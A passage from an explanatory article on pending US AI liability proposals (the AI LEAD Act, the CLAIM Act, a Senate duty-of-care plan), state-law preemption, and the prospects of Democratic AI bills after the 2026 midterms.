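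The bill has made little progress. The last action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still described it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, someone would have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals are at an even earlier stage. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when people misuse those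 models.

The Senate negotiators who want to combine a duty of care with a ban on state AI laws have considered enforcement by officials. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan. An official can act before anyone is hurt, but the proposal targets catastrophes, and a secretary worried about those may spend little time on nudification.

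By contrast, the White House still wants Congress to stop states from penalising developers for what third parties do. If "penalize" included damages, the developer in the first example could skip its $2 million fix unless federal law made it liable.

Such a law is more likely to get a hearing because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced systems and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. They have not named a specific bill, and President Trump could veto any they pass.
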